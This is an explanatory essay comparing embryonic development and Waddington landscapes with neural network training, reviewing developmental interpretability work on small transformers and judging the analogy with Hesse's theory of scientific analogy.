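# Developmental Biology Analogies in the Study of Neural Network Training

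## Embryos, neural networks in training, and why people compare them

Developmental biology is the study of how a fertilized egg becomes an animal or a plant. Researchers who work on artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, face a similar question about how training turns a network of random numbers into something that writes fluent prose. Some of them have borrowed terms from biology, including stages, differentiation, branching valleys and, in one case, the embryology of a language model. The comparison is useful only if it has helped someone learn more about training, and judging that requires some knowledge of both subjects.

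### From one cell to a body

An animal begins as a single cell that divides repeatedly. Nearly every cell in the resulting body carries the same genome, or full set of genes. A muscle cell and a neuron differ in which of those genes they express, meaning which they use to make proteins. Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002), in *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, trace the whole construction of the embryo to this selective expression, which controls how cells multiply, specialize according to position, signal to their neighbors and move to form tissues. These processes happen at once and without a central controller, as each cell responds to its own copy of the genome and its own surroundings.

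The switching depends on proteins called transcription factors, which bind to stretches of DNA near or far from a gene and turn its use up or down. These proteins usually work in combination. Gilbert and Rice (2016) give the lens of a chick's eye as an example in *Principles of Differentiation and Morphogenesis*. A cell can make crystallin, a lens protein, only if it contains both Pax6 and Sox2. Pax6 is present early on throughout the outer layer of the head. Sox2 appears only where the future retina touches that layer, so contact between the two tissues determines which patch becomes lens.

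Pax6 also binds to the control region of its own gene, so the gene stays on after the original signal has stopped. Loops like this help explain what Alberts and colleagues call cell memory, in which a cell's behavior depends on signals its ancestors received as well as current ones.

Biologists describe development as a narrowing of what each cell can become. The fertilized egg can give rise to every cell type, but its descendants can give rise to fewer and fewer until each commits to one fate, a step that EBSCO's *Cell determination and differentiation* treats as irreversible. Differentiation, the process by which initially similar parts become specialized and distinct, then gives the cell its final structure and function. However, biologists have grown whole mammals by transplanting the nuclei of adult cells into eggs whose own nuclei had been removed. The unused genes therefore remain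 intact, and the embryo's ordinary conditions keep a cell on its path.

Some differences between cells begin without an instruction. In early mammalian embryos, the cells look alike until there are eight of them. Brueckner and Tkacik (2026) note that the first visible asymmetry then arises spontaneously, possibly because the embryo amplifies small random differences already present.

### From random weights to a working network

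A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A large language model has billions of weights. Before training starts, engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the number and kinds of layers and how they connect.

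Training also needs data, a task and a rule for changing the weights. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures prediction error. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred about 4.6. Averaged over the data, this gives the loss L for a particular setting of all the weights, θ. Gradient descent then repeats one small step:

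θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Calculating the gradient over an entire dataset at every step would take too much computation. In practice, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains, training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step is only roughly downhill.

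A training run is one complete pass through this process, from random start to finished model. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but researchers have to measure whether they also end with different abilities.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of a training run. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a language model with checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. They are closer together early in the run because behavior changes fastest there and storing every step would take too much space. An embryologist who preserves embryos at successive ages gets a similar series, but each embryo is a different individual, and it is dead. Checkpoints come from the same run, and a researcher can restart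 training from any of them under changed conditions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, a degree of access that few sciences have. Access to the largest models is more limited. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra observed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers can even more rarely compare several runs of a large model. As a result, much of the developmental evidence comes from small models.

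Most current language models are transformers, whose characteristic part is the attention head. For each position in a text, a head assigns more or less importance to the positions up to that point and carries information forward from them. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a very small transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each, trained for 50,000 steps. At the start, its sixteen heads share one design and differ only in their random weights. By the end, two heads in the first layer attend mainly to the previous token and another attends to the current one. Two heads in the second layer have become induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, if "the cat" has already occurred, they make the model more likely to predict "cat" after a second "the". The word "differentiation" is initially appealing here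 because similar parts come to do different jobs.

### A ball on a curved surface

Embryologists and machine learning researchers share a second vocabulary, taken from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to a rule. Kadiyala, Sprinzak and colleagues (2025) explain it for biologists in *From genes to patterns*. The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a cell, these numbers are the amounts of its gene products, and for a network in training, they are its weights.

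If the list has only two numbers, every state is a point on a map, and a function called the potential can give each point a height. A ball on this surface rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a hollow, which is an attractor. The attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there. Ridges separate the basins, and the lowest point along a ridge between two basins is a saddle, where the ground falls on two sides and rises on the other two. The ground near a saddle is almost level, so a ball slows down there, and two balls that arrive close together may leave in opposite directions.

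A formula makes this concrete. Take the potential

V(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + y²/2 − ax

and set a to zero. There are attractors at x = −1 and x = 1 (with y = 0), and a saddle halfway between them. Now raise a slowly, which tilts the surface to the right. The left-hand hollow gets shallower and the saddle creeps toward it, until at a ≈ 0.385 the two meet and vanish. A ball that had been resting on the left rolls all the way to the right. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of resting points as a condition varies smoothly. If a then returns to zero the left-hand hollow comes back, but the ball stays where it is.

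Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022), in *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, describe one kind of cell commitment in these terms. An uncommitted cell sits in a basin between two others, a chemical signal shrinks that basin until its attractor collides with one of the two neighboring saddles, and the cell moves to the fate on that side. The Pax6 loop also fits this vocabulary, since a gene that promotes its own activity can have two attractors, "off" and "on". Biologists have used such models to make predictions. *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions*, an August 2026 study of developing nerve tissue, reports that a landscape model correctly predicted the proportions of cell types in lab-grown human tissue, although human and mouse cells develop at different speeds.

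For a neural network, the height of the landscape is the loss. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes a hilly landscape over the space of weights, now usually called the loss landscape. In one respect this picture is more literal than in biology, because researchers can compute the loss at any setting of the weights, while biologists have to infer the surface from how cells behave. But the loss landscape has millions or billions of dimensions, and resting points are harder to find in it than the drawing suggests. The March 2024 post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, which otherwise favors the biological comparison, acknowledges that realistic language models do not move from one isolated resting point to the next during training, since the loss shows no series of plateaus and the gradient never comes close to zero. A claim that a large model passed a saddle point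 at step 9,000 is therefore a hypothesis that needs evidence beyond the picture.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they hope to gain

*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) classed training as "development", but defined the term broadly enough to include everything that happens after a scientist writes down an algorithm. Saphra prefers to compare training with evolution, but one of Saphra's reasons for studying origins applies equally well to embryology, namely that a structure in a finished network may be left over from earlier in training. For example, image classifiers performed better when researchers kept them from forming neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, even though such neurons look indispensable.

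Developmental interpretability, the research program that took embryos as its model, explains a trained network by studying how its structure formed. Its founding document, the July 2023 post *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, grew out of a meeting between AI safety researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that connects learning to the geometry of the loss landscape. The name refers to a parallel with developmental biologists, who also try to understand a finished, self-assembling system through the key steps in its formation. A footnote acknowledges the influence of René Thom, the mathematician who developed catastrophe theory, which classifies the sudden changes that gradual causes can produce.

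The hope was to save researchers a great deal of work, since nobody can read billions of weights one at a time. If most of a network's structure forms in a manageable number of reorganizations, researchers can study each one as it happens and combine the results into an account of the finished network. The post called these reorganizations phase transitions, after the physicists' term for changes like freezing. It also gave a reason to expect the results to carry over between networks. Every mouse is unique, yet the organs of all mice fit together in the same way, and biology depends on that. Wang and colleagues later found something similar in four training runs of their small transformer with different random seeds. The same sorts of token occupied the same regions of a map of the model's internal responses, though four runs of one tiny architecture are limited evidence about networks in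 general.

Much of the motive was safety. Tests of a model's outputs can miss what it is computing, so the founders wanted to detect structural changes during training, trace them to particular weights and, in the best case, prevent a dangerous change or abort the run. They acknowledged that the plan could fail in several ways. Most important structures might build up gradually rather than form in transitions. Transitions might be so frequent that sorting them saves no work, or so large that understanding each one requires interpreting the whole network again. Researchers might also understand every transition separately but be unable to combine what they learned.

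Timaeus, the organization that some of these researchers launched in October 2023, called the first of these worries the strongest criticism it knew. The transitions its researchers found in small transformers were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps, so in February 2024 Timaeus reported that it had begun to follow biologists in calling them developmental stages. The new term no longer implies that the transitions are sudden, but researchers can still hope to find only a few of them. In a talk the same month, *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, Hoogland (2024) extended the analogy by describing training as a passage from a "pluripotent" state, one with many possible fates, to a "differentiated" form.

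Simon and colleagues want a theory of training modeled on mechanics rather than biology, with exact laws for coarse quantities such as the loss. They compare biology to mechanistic interpretability, the work of taking trained networks apart to see how they compute.

### Predict, intervene, design

A comparison can be vivid and still leave researchers where they were. A way to tell the difference comes from a June 2026 position paper that does not concern embryos at all. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that the field patches the faults of finished models when it should ask why training produced them. They propose three abilities as signs of progress toward a science of training:

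- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
- **Intervene:** recognize during a run that training is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the desired properties in advance and construct a procedure that reliably produces them.

Prediction, intervention and design are increasingly difficult, and researchers have made less progress on each than on the one before. Laboratories can predict the loss well from model size and computing budget, but prediction works much less well for finer questions, such as which passages a large model will memorize. On intervention, Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and so confirmed that this structure caused a later jump in grammatical ability. Design is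 mostly not yet possible. For example, matching the share of women in each profession in the training data to US labor statistics does not make an image generator show women at those rates, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

Someone can pass these tests without understanding training, by fitting a curve to old runs or trying settings until one works. Biderman and colleagues make this point and treat the three abilities as necessary signs of a theory, not as the theory itself. A prediction also does not have to be an equation. Their example is Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimeters long and inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

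The same standard suits developmental analogies, provided that the analogy helps produce the prediction. Calling attention heads "differentiated" predicts nothing. But a researcher might reason from embryos that heads lose options as they specialize. To test this, the researcher could take checkpoints from successive points in one training run, change the data to push a head toward a different role, and see whether the head is harder to change in later checkpoints. Someone looking only at the loss curve would be unlikely to think of that experiment, and the result could contradict the analogy. If the prediction held, the experiment would also show how late in training an intervention can still work. Design would further require a training procedure that determines in advance which roles the heads take on, and does so consistently across seeds.

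## Deciding what corresponds to what

Researchers can't test the claim that training is like development until they specify what corresponds to the cell, the genome, the environment and time. They have given different answers, even within one group. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues treated pieces of text as the cells. Five months later, in *Patterning*, two of them (Wang and Murfet, 2026) compared the training text to the chemicals around a cell, which makes the network the cell. Both comparisons may be useful, but a conclusion drawn from one does not carry over to the other.

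### Likenesses, differences and open questions

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse worked out a procedure for judging scientific analogies. It lists the features of the familiar system and the system under study in two columns, with corresponding items side by side, and sorts them into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates these groups with billiard balls as a model of gas molecules. The positive analogy contains the known likenesses, such as having mass. The negative analogy contains the known differences, such as color, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy contains whatever nobody has checked yet, such as whether molecules scatter off each other the way billiard balls do. Most of an analogy's value for research comes from this third group, because it gives researchers questions to investigate.

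A long list of similarities is not evidence in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", for swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", for line segments. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of equal length to do so, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

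Hesse therefore distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between the columns, from vertical relations, the connections within a column. She required that the vertical relations be causal and that the known differences between the systems not include the causes that matter in the familiar one. By the second requirement, the comparison of heat to a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers both requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to test this. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods.

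In the lens cells of the previous section, for example, the Pax6 loop helps a cell keep its identity. An attention head that has become an induction head looks similar because it has also acquired a lasting role. But the analogy is weak in its vertical relation, because nothing in an attention head obviously corresponds to a gene that activates itself. The analogy therefore gives no reason to expect an induction head to survive if repeated phrases disappear from the training text. It might survive for some other reason, so the question belongs in the neutral group until someone tests this.

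### Five mappings in use

In Hoogland's analogy, the whole network develops, passing from "pluripotent" to "differentiated" during training. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Hoogland compared the phase transitions described earlier to developmental stages in biology. Daniel Murfet, the other guest, added that nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model's loss curve, and that finding structure in such a smooth process would require finer instruments.

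This mapping is flawed because pluripotency is a property of cells, and an embryo has many cells that develop into the hundreds of different types a body needs at once. The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a slope of branching valleys, now called the Waddington landscape. A network in training resembles one such ball because it has one set of weights and follows one path, so it can reach only one fate.

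Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* by treating each hidden unit of a network as a cell. They saw nearly identical units split, in a repeatable order, into units that stored different handwritten digits.

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, reasoned in the other direction, from machine learning to biology. They compared development to a variational autoencoder, a network whose first half (the encoder) compresses data such as pictures of horses into a short list of numbers, and whose second half (the decoder) expands such a list into a new picture of a horse. Evolution corresponds to the encoder, the genome to the compressed list, and the growing embryo to the decoder. They were dissatisfied with the usual metaphors for the genome. The parts of a blueprint match the parts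 of the building, but genes do not match parts of the body in this way, and a blueprint does not explain how to build anything. A program suggests explicit instructions carried out in order. A recipe leaves room for variation but is too vague to turn into mathematics.

In Mitchell and Cheney's scheme, evolution corresponds to training, and development corresponds to the trained decoder producing a single picture. Citing them to show that training resembles the growth of an embryo therefore misreads their comparison. They also note that an embryo, unlike the network, has to build its own decoder repeatedly as it grows, and that it alters the compressed variables in the process.

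Naomi Saphra also compares training to evolution in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Saphra criticizes researchers who examine only the finished network and explain each feature by the purpose it seems to serve. Saphra grants that gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution", but borrows other possible explanations from evolution. A feature might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it has lost the function it had earlier in training. It might have been a prerequisite for something that formed later, as light sensing was for the complex eye, or it might be a side effect that never had a function.

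One example comes from Saphra's own research. Saphra's coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that the runs had entered different basins of the loss landscape, but the runs in one cluster might just have been slower and would eventually have joined the other. Only the intermediate checkpoints could show which explanation was right. Models near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the basin explanation, although some other models crossed to the better cluster.

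The selective neurons described earlier, which Saphra discussed with Quanta Magazine, may be vestigial, since image classifiers do better without them. But a vestige must once have been useful, and preventing the neurons from forming does not test whether they were. A researcher could test this by disabling them at an early checkpoint and a late one. If they are vestigial, the early network should get worse and the late one should not. Saphra makes the general point in the essay that watching training is not enough to support a causal claim, which requires an intervention.

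| Mapping | What corresponds to what | What one can infer | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland | Network = embryo; training steps = age | Training may divide into a manageable number of stages | Many cells with different fates; cell division |
| Boukacem and colleagues | Hidden unit = cell; training = differentiation | Units with similar final roles should share a path until late in training | Cell division, since the number of units is fixed |
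| Wang and colleagues | Token in its context = cell; responses of the heads = gene expression; checkpoint = age | Which kinds of text the network handles alike, and when they separate | Ancestry, division, and signals between cells |
| Mitchell and Cheney | Training = evolution; compressed layer = genome; decoding = development | Why most traits depend on many genes, and why development tolerates noise | A decoder that builds itself |
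| Saphra | Training = evolution; internal structure = trait | A structure may be a leftover, a prerequisite or a side effect | Reproduction and selection within a population |

The three mappings that treat training as development have no clear counterpart for the genome. The architecture is one candidate, because engineers fix it in advance and every seed shares it. Saphra's mapping has a different gap, because no run inherits anything from another. Training with several seeds does produce a varied population, and Saphra uses that variation to find out which structures go with which behavior.

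### A token as a cell

*Embryology of a Language Model* is the most detailed attempt to carry out one of these mappings. It studies the small transformer described earlier, which has 3 million weights and sixteen attention heads. Each "cell" is a token together with the text before it. Biologists characterize a cell by its gene expression profile, a list of how active each of its genes is. Wang and colleagues made a similar list for each token using a quantity called susceptibility.

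Susceptibility measures how one head bears on one particular prediction. To estimate it, the researchers take the weights at a checkpoint and vary them at random many times, in such a way that variations that raise the overall loss a lot are rare. They then compare two quantities: φ, the change in overall loss that comes from varying this head alone, and ℓ − L, the loss on the chosen token minus the overall loss. The susceptibility is their covariance, meaning the extent to which they rise and fall together, with the sign reversed:

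χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose a head had only two equally likely variations, one that changes nothing and one that raises the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" by 0.50, which is 0.48 more than the average increase across tokens. The covariance is then 0.0024 and the susceptibility −0.0024. A negative value means that damage to the head also makes this prediction worse, so the head supports it. Wang and colleagues call this expression. If damage to the head makes the token more probable, the value is positive, which they call suppression.

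With sixteen heads, every token gets a profile of sixteen numbers. Wang and colleagues calculated profiles for 260,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from thirteen collections of text that included computer code, patents and emails. They then used UMAP, a program that biologists also apply to gene expression, to draw the profiles as points in two or three dimensions. UMAP tries to keep each point close to the points that were its neighbors in the original sixteen dimensions. The researchers colored the points by type of token, such as word beginnings, digits and spaces. The result was a long striped shape that they named the "rainbow serpent" and described with a head, a tail, a back and a belly. They drew it at four checkpoints:

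- **Step 900:** the body is thin and the colors are mixed.
- **Step 9,000:** a cluster of spacing tokens (spaces, line breaks and the like) lies apart from the body, where the colors are still mostly mixed.
- **Step 17,500:** the induction heads have formed, the body is thicker and striped, and the spacing cluster touches it near the tail.
- **Step 49,900:** the spacing cluster has joined the body at both ends and sticks out as a "spacing fin".

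The serpent is long because one direction accounts for nearly all the variation. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. It is close to a plain average over the sixteen heads, so a token's position along the serpent mostly reflects whether the network as a whole supports or suppresses it. The share left for all other components grew about fourfold, from 1.19% to 4.81%. These figures are the closest the study comes to measuring differentiation. They show that the heads respond to any given token almost in unison early in training and somewhat less so later.

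The second component runs from belly to back and largely separates the induction heads, and the first-layer heads that feed them, from the rest of the network. Its share of the variance among tokens that complete a repeated phrase rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Earlier work had identified the induction heads and dated their formation to roughly this period, so the thickening along this axis served as a check on the method.

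The spacing fin, which was new, consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, as in indented code. Points farther out on the fin tend to have longer runs of spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the network has some mechanism, perhaps spread over many heads, for distinguishing and counting these tokens, but they have not found out how it works. They also warn that the fin may be prominent because their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

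The similarity among the four seeds extends to the fin, although different heads produce it. Seed 1, for example, has two induction heads and seed 2 has one. The researchers call this similarity a universal body plan. But the four runs shared their architecture, tokenizer and source of training text, so comparing them cannot show which of these is responsible for the plan. The fin's development also varied, with its tokens splitting off from the body early in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

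### What the projection can distort

No flat drawing can preserve all the distances among points in sixteen dimensions. UMAP favors distances between close neighbors over large-scale ones, so the length of the serpent and the width of a gap mean little. It also tends to draw crowded and sparse regions at similar density. If the user sets the number of neighbors too low, it can create clusters that do not exist in the data.

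To address these problems, Wang and colleagues redrew the serpent with neighbor counts from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000 and discarded any feature that did not appear in every version. They also supported the main observations with numbers that do not depend on UMAP, such as the variance shares above.

The fin is harder to judge. It disappears in an ordinary plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in a dense cluster in the middle of the head. The researchers conclude that the information separating these tokens lies in the fourth component or beyond. The first three components account for 98.39% of the variance, so the serpent's most striking organ comes from the remaining 1.6%. The fin still reflects a real difference, because the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens, calculated without any projection, also change with the number of spaces before them.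 However, the size of this difference in the picture does not indicate its importance.

The claim that a cluster leaves the body and later rejoins it deserves less confidence. It depends on gaps between groups of points, which UMAP represents poorly, and it fits only two of the four seeds. However, the gap at step 9,000 remained when the neighbor count was raised from 45 to 125.

### What the embryological words added

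Most of the anatomical terms translate fully into statistics. Head-to-tail is the first component, belly-to-back is the second, and thickening is an increase in the second component's share. In Hesse's terms, the horizontal relations are present, but the main vertical relation, which is causal, is missing. A cell's position in an embryo helps to cause what it becomes, because cells respond to signals from their surroundings. A token's position in the serpent has no causal effect, because it only summarizes sixteen numbers that the researchers had already calculated.

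The vocabulary did affect what the researchers looked for. After they saw the induction heads appear as a change in the shape of the body, they searched for other large changes in shape and found the fin. The vocabulary was useful in the same way as Franklin's list, because it suggested where to look. It also carries a risk that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because people go on to produce data that fit it, and researchers who picture a serpent may well find more organs this way.

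Later work by the same group suggests that the measurement does not depend on the embryo analogy. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to a larger model, Pythia-14M, and compared the method to shining light on a molecule to learn its structure. They removed the dominant first component, found 510 clusters of tokens with an algorithm that works on the profiles themselves, and called UMAP's role "purely illustrative". Half of the clusters matched features that a different technique had found in a related model. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, which partly answers the worry that the method works only on tiny networks. Because the clusters come from a finished model, this analysis does not track change over time as the embryo analogy did.

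Wang and Murfet went back to the 3-million-weight architecture and trained new models in which the tokens at the induction end of the second component counted zero, one, two or four times as much toward the loss, with four models for each setting. When those tokens did not count at all, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the second component did not show its usual growth. When they counted two or four times as much, induction heads formed earlier, and the models at four often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. The failure at zero is not surprising, because training does little to develop the ability to predict repeated phrases when doing so doesn't lower the loss. The more notable result is that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens. In smaller checks, Wang and Murfet also stunted the spacing fin and produced a similar fin for brackets and other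 delimiters.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a cell choosing between two fates. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, using examples that a network could also classify just by comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Ordinarily, most networks learned to count and some learned to check the nesting. When Wang and Murfet added sequences that they had calculated would be hard for the nesting solution, all 100 new networks learned to count. A second kind of addition led more networks to check the nesting. Wang and Murfet had meant to achieve this by making the counting solution more complex, but they made the nesting solution simpler instead.

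Wang and Murfet liken this to morphogens, the chemicals that guide cells toward their fates in an embryo. They chose their examples using an equation for how a network's internal structure responds to small changes in its data, which can be derived without knowing about morphogens. They also write that a small change in a cell's surroundings can have a large effect if it comes at the right time, but their experiments did not test this idea in networks. They changed the data only from the start of training, so whether the same change would have a larger effect at step 5,000 than at step 30,000 still belongs in Hesse's third group.

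## Drawing a Waddington landscape

Waddington's landscape began as a picture of experiments on embryos, and biologists have since developed several ways to calculate it. Researchers who compare neural network training to a ball rolling through branching valleys may mean any of these versions, and each needs different evidence.

### The drawings of 1940 and 1957

Embryologists of the 1930s knew that a region of the embryo called the organizer can divert neighboring tissue toward a different fate, but only while that tissue can still respond. *The landscape metaphor in development* (Fusco, Carrer and Serrelli, 2014) describes how Waddington first drew this loss of options as a branching track, with the uncommitted tissue at the root and its possible fates at the tips. He then turned the tracks into valleys, and a painting of the result became the frontispiece of his book *Organisers and Genes*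 (1940). Unlike the tracks, valleys could show that tissue pushed off its normal course tends to return to it, with steeper sides representing tissue that is harder to divert.

The famous version of Waddington's landscape is a drawing in *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957). A marble sits at the top of a tilted surface, above a valley that forks repeatedly toward the bottom edge. Each fork leaves the marble with fewer possible endpoints. The ridges between the valleys grow taller toward the bottom, which represents canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite disturbance. A companion drawing shows the surface from underneath, where a network of ropes pulls it into shape. The ropes represent gene products, and the pegs that anchor them to the ground represent genes. Because the ropes connect to each other, a change in one gene can alter several valleys.

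The drawings don't specify what the marble is or what the axes measure. According to Mani's *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, Francis Crick took the marble to be a single cell, whereas Waddington meant the whole embryo. Fusco and colleagues report that some biologists take the axes to be the amounts of all the substances in a cell, while others take distance toward the viewer as time and side-to-side position as the cell's observable character. If the axes are amounts of gene products, the ropes represent the same things a second time. Nicol-Benoit, le Goff and Michel (2013), in *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics*, object that a surface in ordinary space has only two horizontal directions, enough for two genes, so a myriad of genes pulling on it "does not make sense".

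### Valleys that split and valleys that vanish

To make the picture mathematical, let x be the cell's state and V(x) the height of the surface. The cell moves according to

dx/dt = −dV/dx

so its speed equals the steepness of the slope. A real marble would pick up speed and overshoot the bottom. This one moves as if through syrup and stops where the ground is level. Gradient descent follows the same rule in small separate steps.

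The simplest branching valley is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2

where b is a condition that changes slowly, such as the strength of a chemical signal. The cell then moves at the rate bx − x³. When b is below zero, the only resting point is the bottom of a single valley at x = 0. When b is above zero, that point has become a ridge, with valleys on either side at x = √b and x = −√b. At b = 1 they lie at 1 and −1. A cell left almost exactly on the ridge hesitates, because its distance from the top grows in proportion to itself. Starting 0.001 away, it needs about seven units of time to get clear, and the side on which it started decides where it ends.

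This split depends on perfect symmetry. Adding a slight tilt, −0.01x, changes what happens. The original valley now bends smoothly to the right as b increases, and at b ≈ 0.09 a second valley appears on the left, with a ridge already separating the two. A cell in the original valley never comes to a fork. (The tilt and b together make up the cusp of catastrophe theory.)

Ferrell (2012), in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, argues that when one cell induces another to change its fate, a valley disappears instead of splitting. The one-gene circuit that Nicol-Benoit and colleagues use to build a landscape can show this. Its protein F activates its own gene, as Pax6 does in the lens, but only when two copies pair up. If F₂ is the number of pairs, the total amount of F changes at the rate

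dF/dt = s₀ + 20F₂/(3 + F₂) − F, with F₂ = 0.2(F − 2F₂)²

The term s₀ is background production, the fraction is the extra production due to self-activation, and the last term is breakdown. The height of the landscape is minus the integral of this rate. With s₀ = 0.2 there are valleys at F ≈ 0.3 (gene off) and F ≈ 10.7 (gene on), and a ridge at about 1.2. If a signal raises s₀ past about 0.28, the "off" valley meets the ridge and both vanish, so every cell moves to "on". (The published caption gives s₀ = 0.4 for a curve with two valleys, but at that value the published equation has only one.)

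In the mathematics that Sáez and colleagues use, this kind of disappearance, which they call a fold, is one of two events that typically occur when a single condition changes. It underlies the cell commitment described in the first section, where all the cells take the same fate. The other event is a flip, in which the uncommitted basin has one exit and a change in signals switches the route beyond it from fate A to fate B. Near the switching point, random fluctuations send some cells to each fate, so the embryo can adjust the proportions. Sáez and colleagues propose that mouse cells choose between spinal cord and mesoderm (the tissue that forms muscle and bone) by a flip.

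### Landscapes computed from cells

Researchers can build a landscape from the shape of the decision, without a full list of the genes involved. They group cells by gene expression to find the attractors and the transitions between them, choose a surface from a short catalog of possible arrangements, fit it to the data, and use it to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* fits the surface with approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates cells on many candidate surfaces and keeps the settings whose results resemble the measurements. The axes of such a model are usually combinations of many genes.

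Another method calculates height from probability. If P(x) is the long-run probability of finding a cell in state x, then

U(x) = −ln P(x)

The height of a state in the landscape is −ln P, where P is the probability of finding the whole system in that state. A state that cells occupy 60% of the time has a height of 0.51, and one that they occupy 6% of the time has a height of 2.81, so common states become valleys and rare ones become ridges. The method needs cells that have had time to visit the whole surface. In a simulated gene circuit with three valleys, *Learning the Energy Landscapes of Dynamical Systems via Energetic Variational Optimal Transport* (2026) recovered the known landscape by combining data from two populations that had started near different valleys. A single training run passes through each region of weight space once, so P cannot be estimated from its checkpoints. The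 logarithm in a language model's loss does not help either, because it applies to the probability of a token, not of a state of the whole system.

Neither method assumes that cells take the steepest way down, and most probably don't. Suppose that gene X activates gene Y while Y represses X, and let x and y be their amounts above or below the resting level:

dx/dt = −x − y

dy/dt = x − y

For a potential to exist, the effect of y on the rate of x must equal the effect of x on the rate of y. Here the effects are −1 and +1. In a real cell they depend on separate chemistry, so there is no reason for them to match. The amounts of x and y spiral toward their resting values. One can still draw a bowl of height (x² + y²)/2 under the spiral, and the cell always moves downhill in it, but at 45 degrees to the steepest path.

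Fusco and colleagues describe how Jin Wang's group dealt with this by adding a rotating force to the landscape. In their model, a cell differentiates along one path and returns along a different one. *Chreode* (2026), a machine learning model of how cells change, similarly divides each movement into a downhill part, a rotating part and random noise. Guillemin and Stumpf (2020) also conclude that the classical picture needs such non-equilibrium methods.

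Sáez and colleagues are more optimistic about landscapes, because any typical system that settles down, without permanent cycles or chaos, has a height function that always decreases. But height alone does not determine where a cell goes. In their example, two systems have identical surfaces but different rules for how the downhill motion is deflected, so a cell leaving the same saddle reaches a different valley in each.

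### The loss landscape beside it

Unlike most gene networks, neural network training has a potential by construction, because engineers define the loss first and derive the movement of the weights from it. The weights follow this potential only approximately. Each step has a finite length and depends on a random batch of data, so the overall loss sometimes rises. Engineers also train most language models with variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, that rescale the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. This rescaling resembles the deflection in the example from Sáez and colleagues. Two training methods on the same loss landscape can leave a saddle in different directions and reach different solutions.

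The other correspondences are weaker. If a biologist reads the long axis of Waddington's drawing as time, a marble halfway down is halfway through development. In a loss landscape, every horizontal axis is a weight, and time is only the order in which the network reaches each point during the training run. Distance traveled therefore doesn't show how much time has passed. Early in training, a network may travel farther in 500 steps than in the next 5,000.

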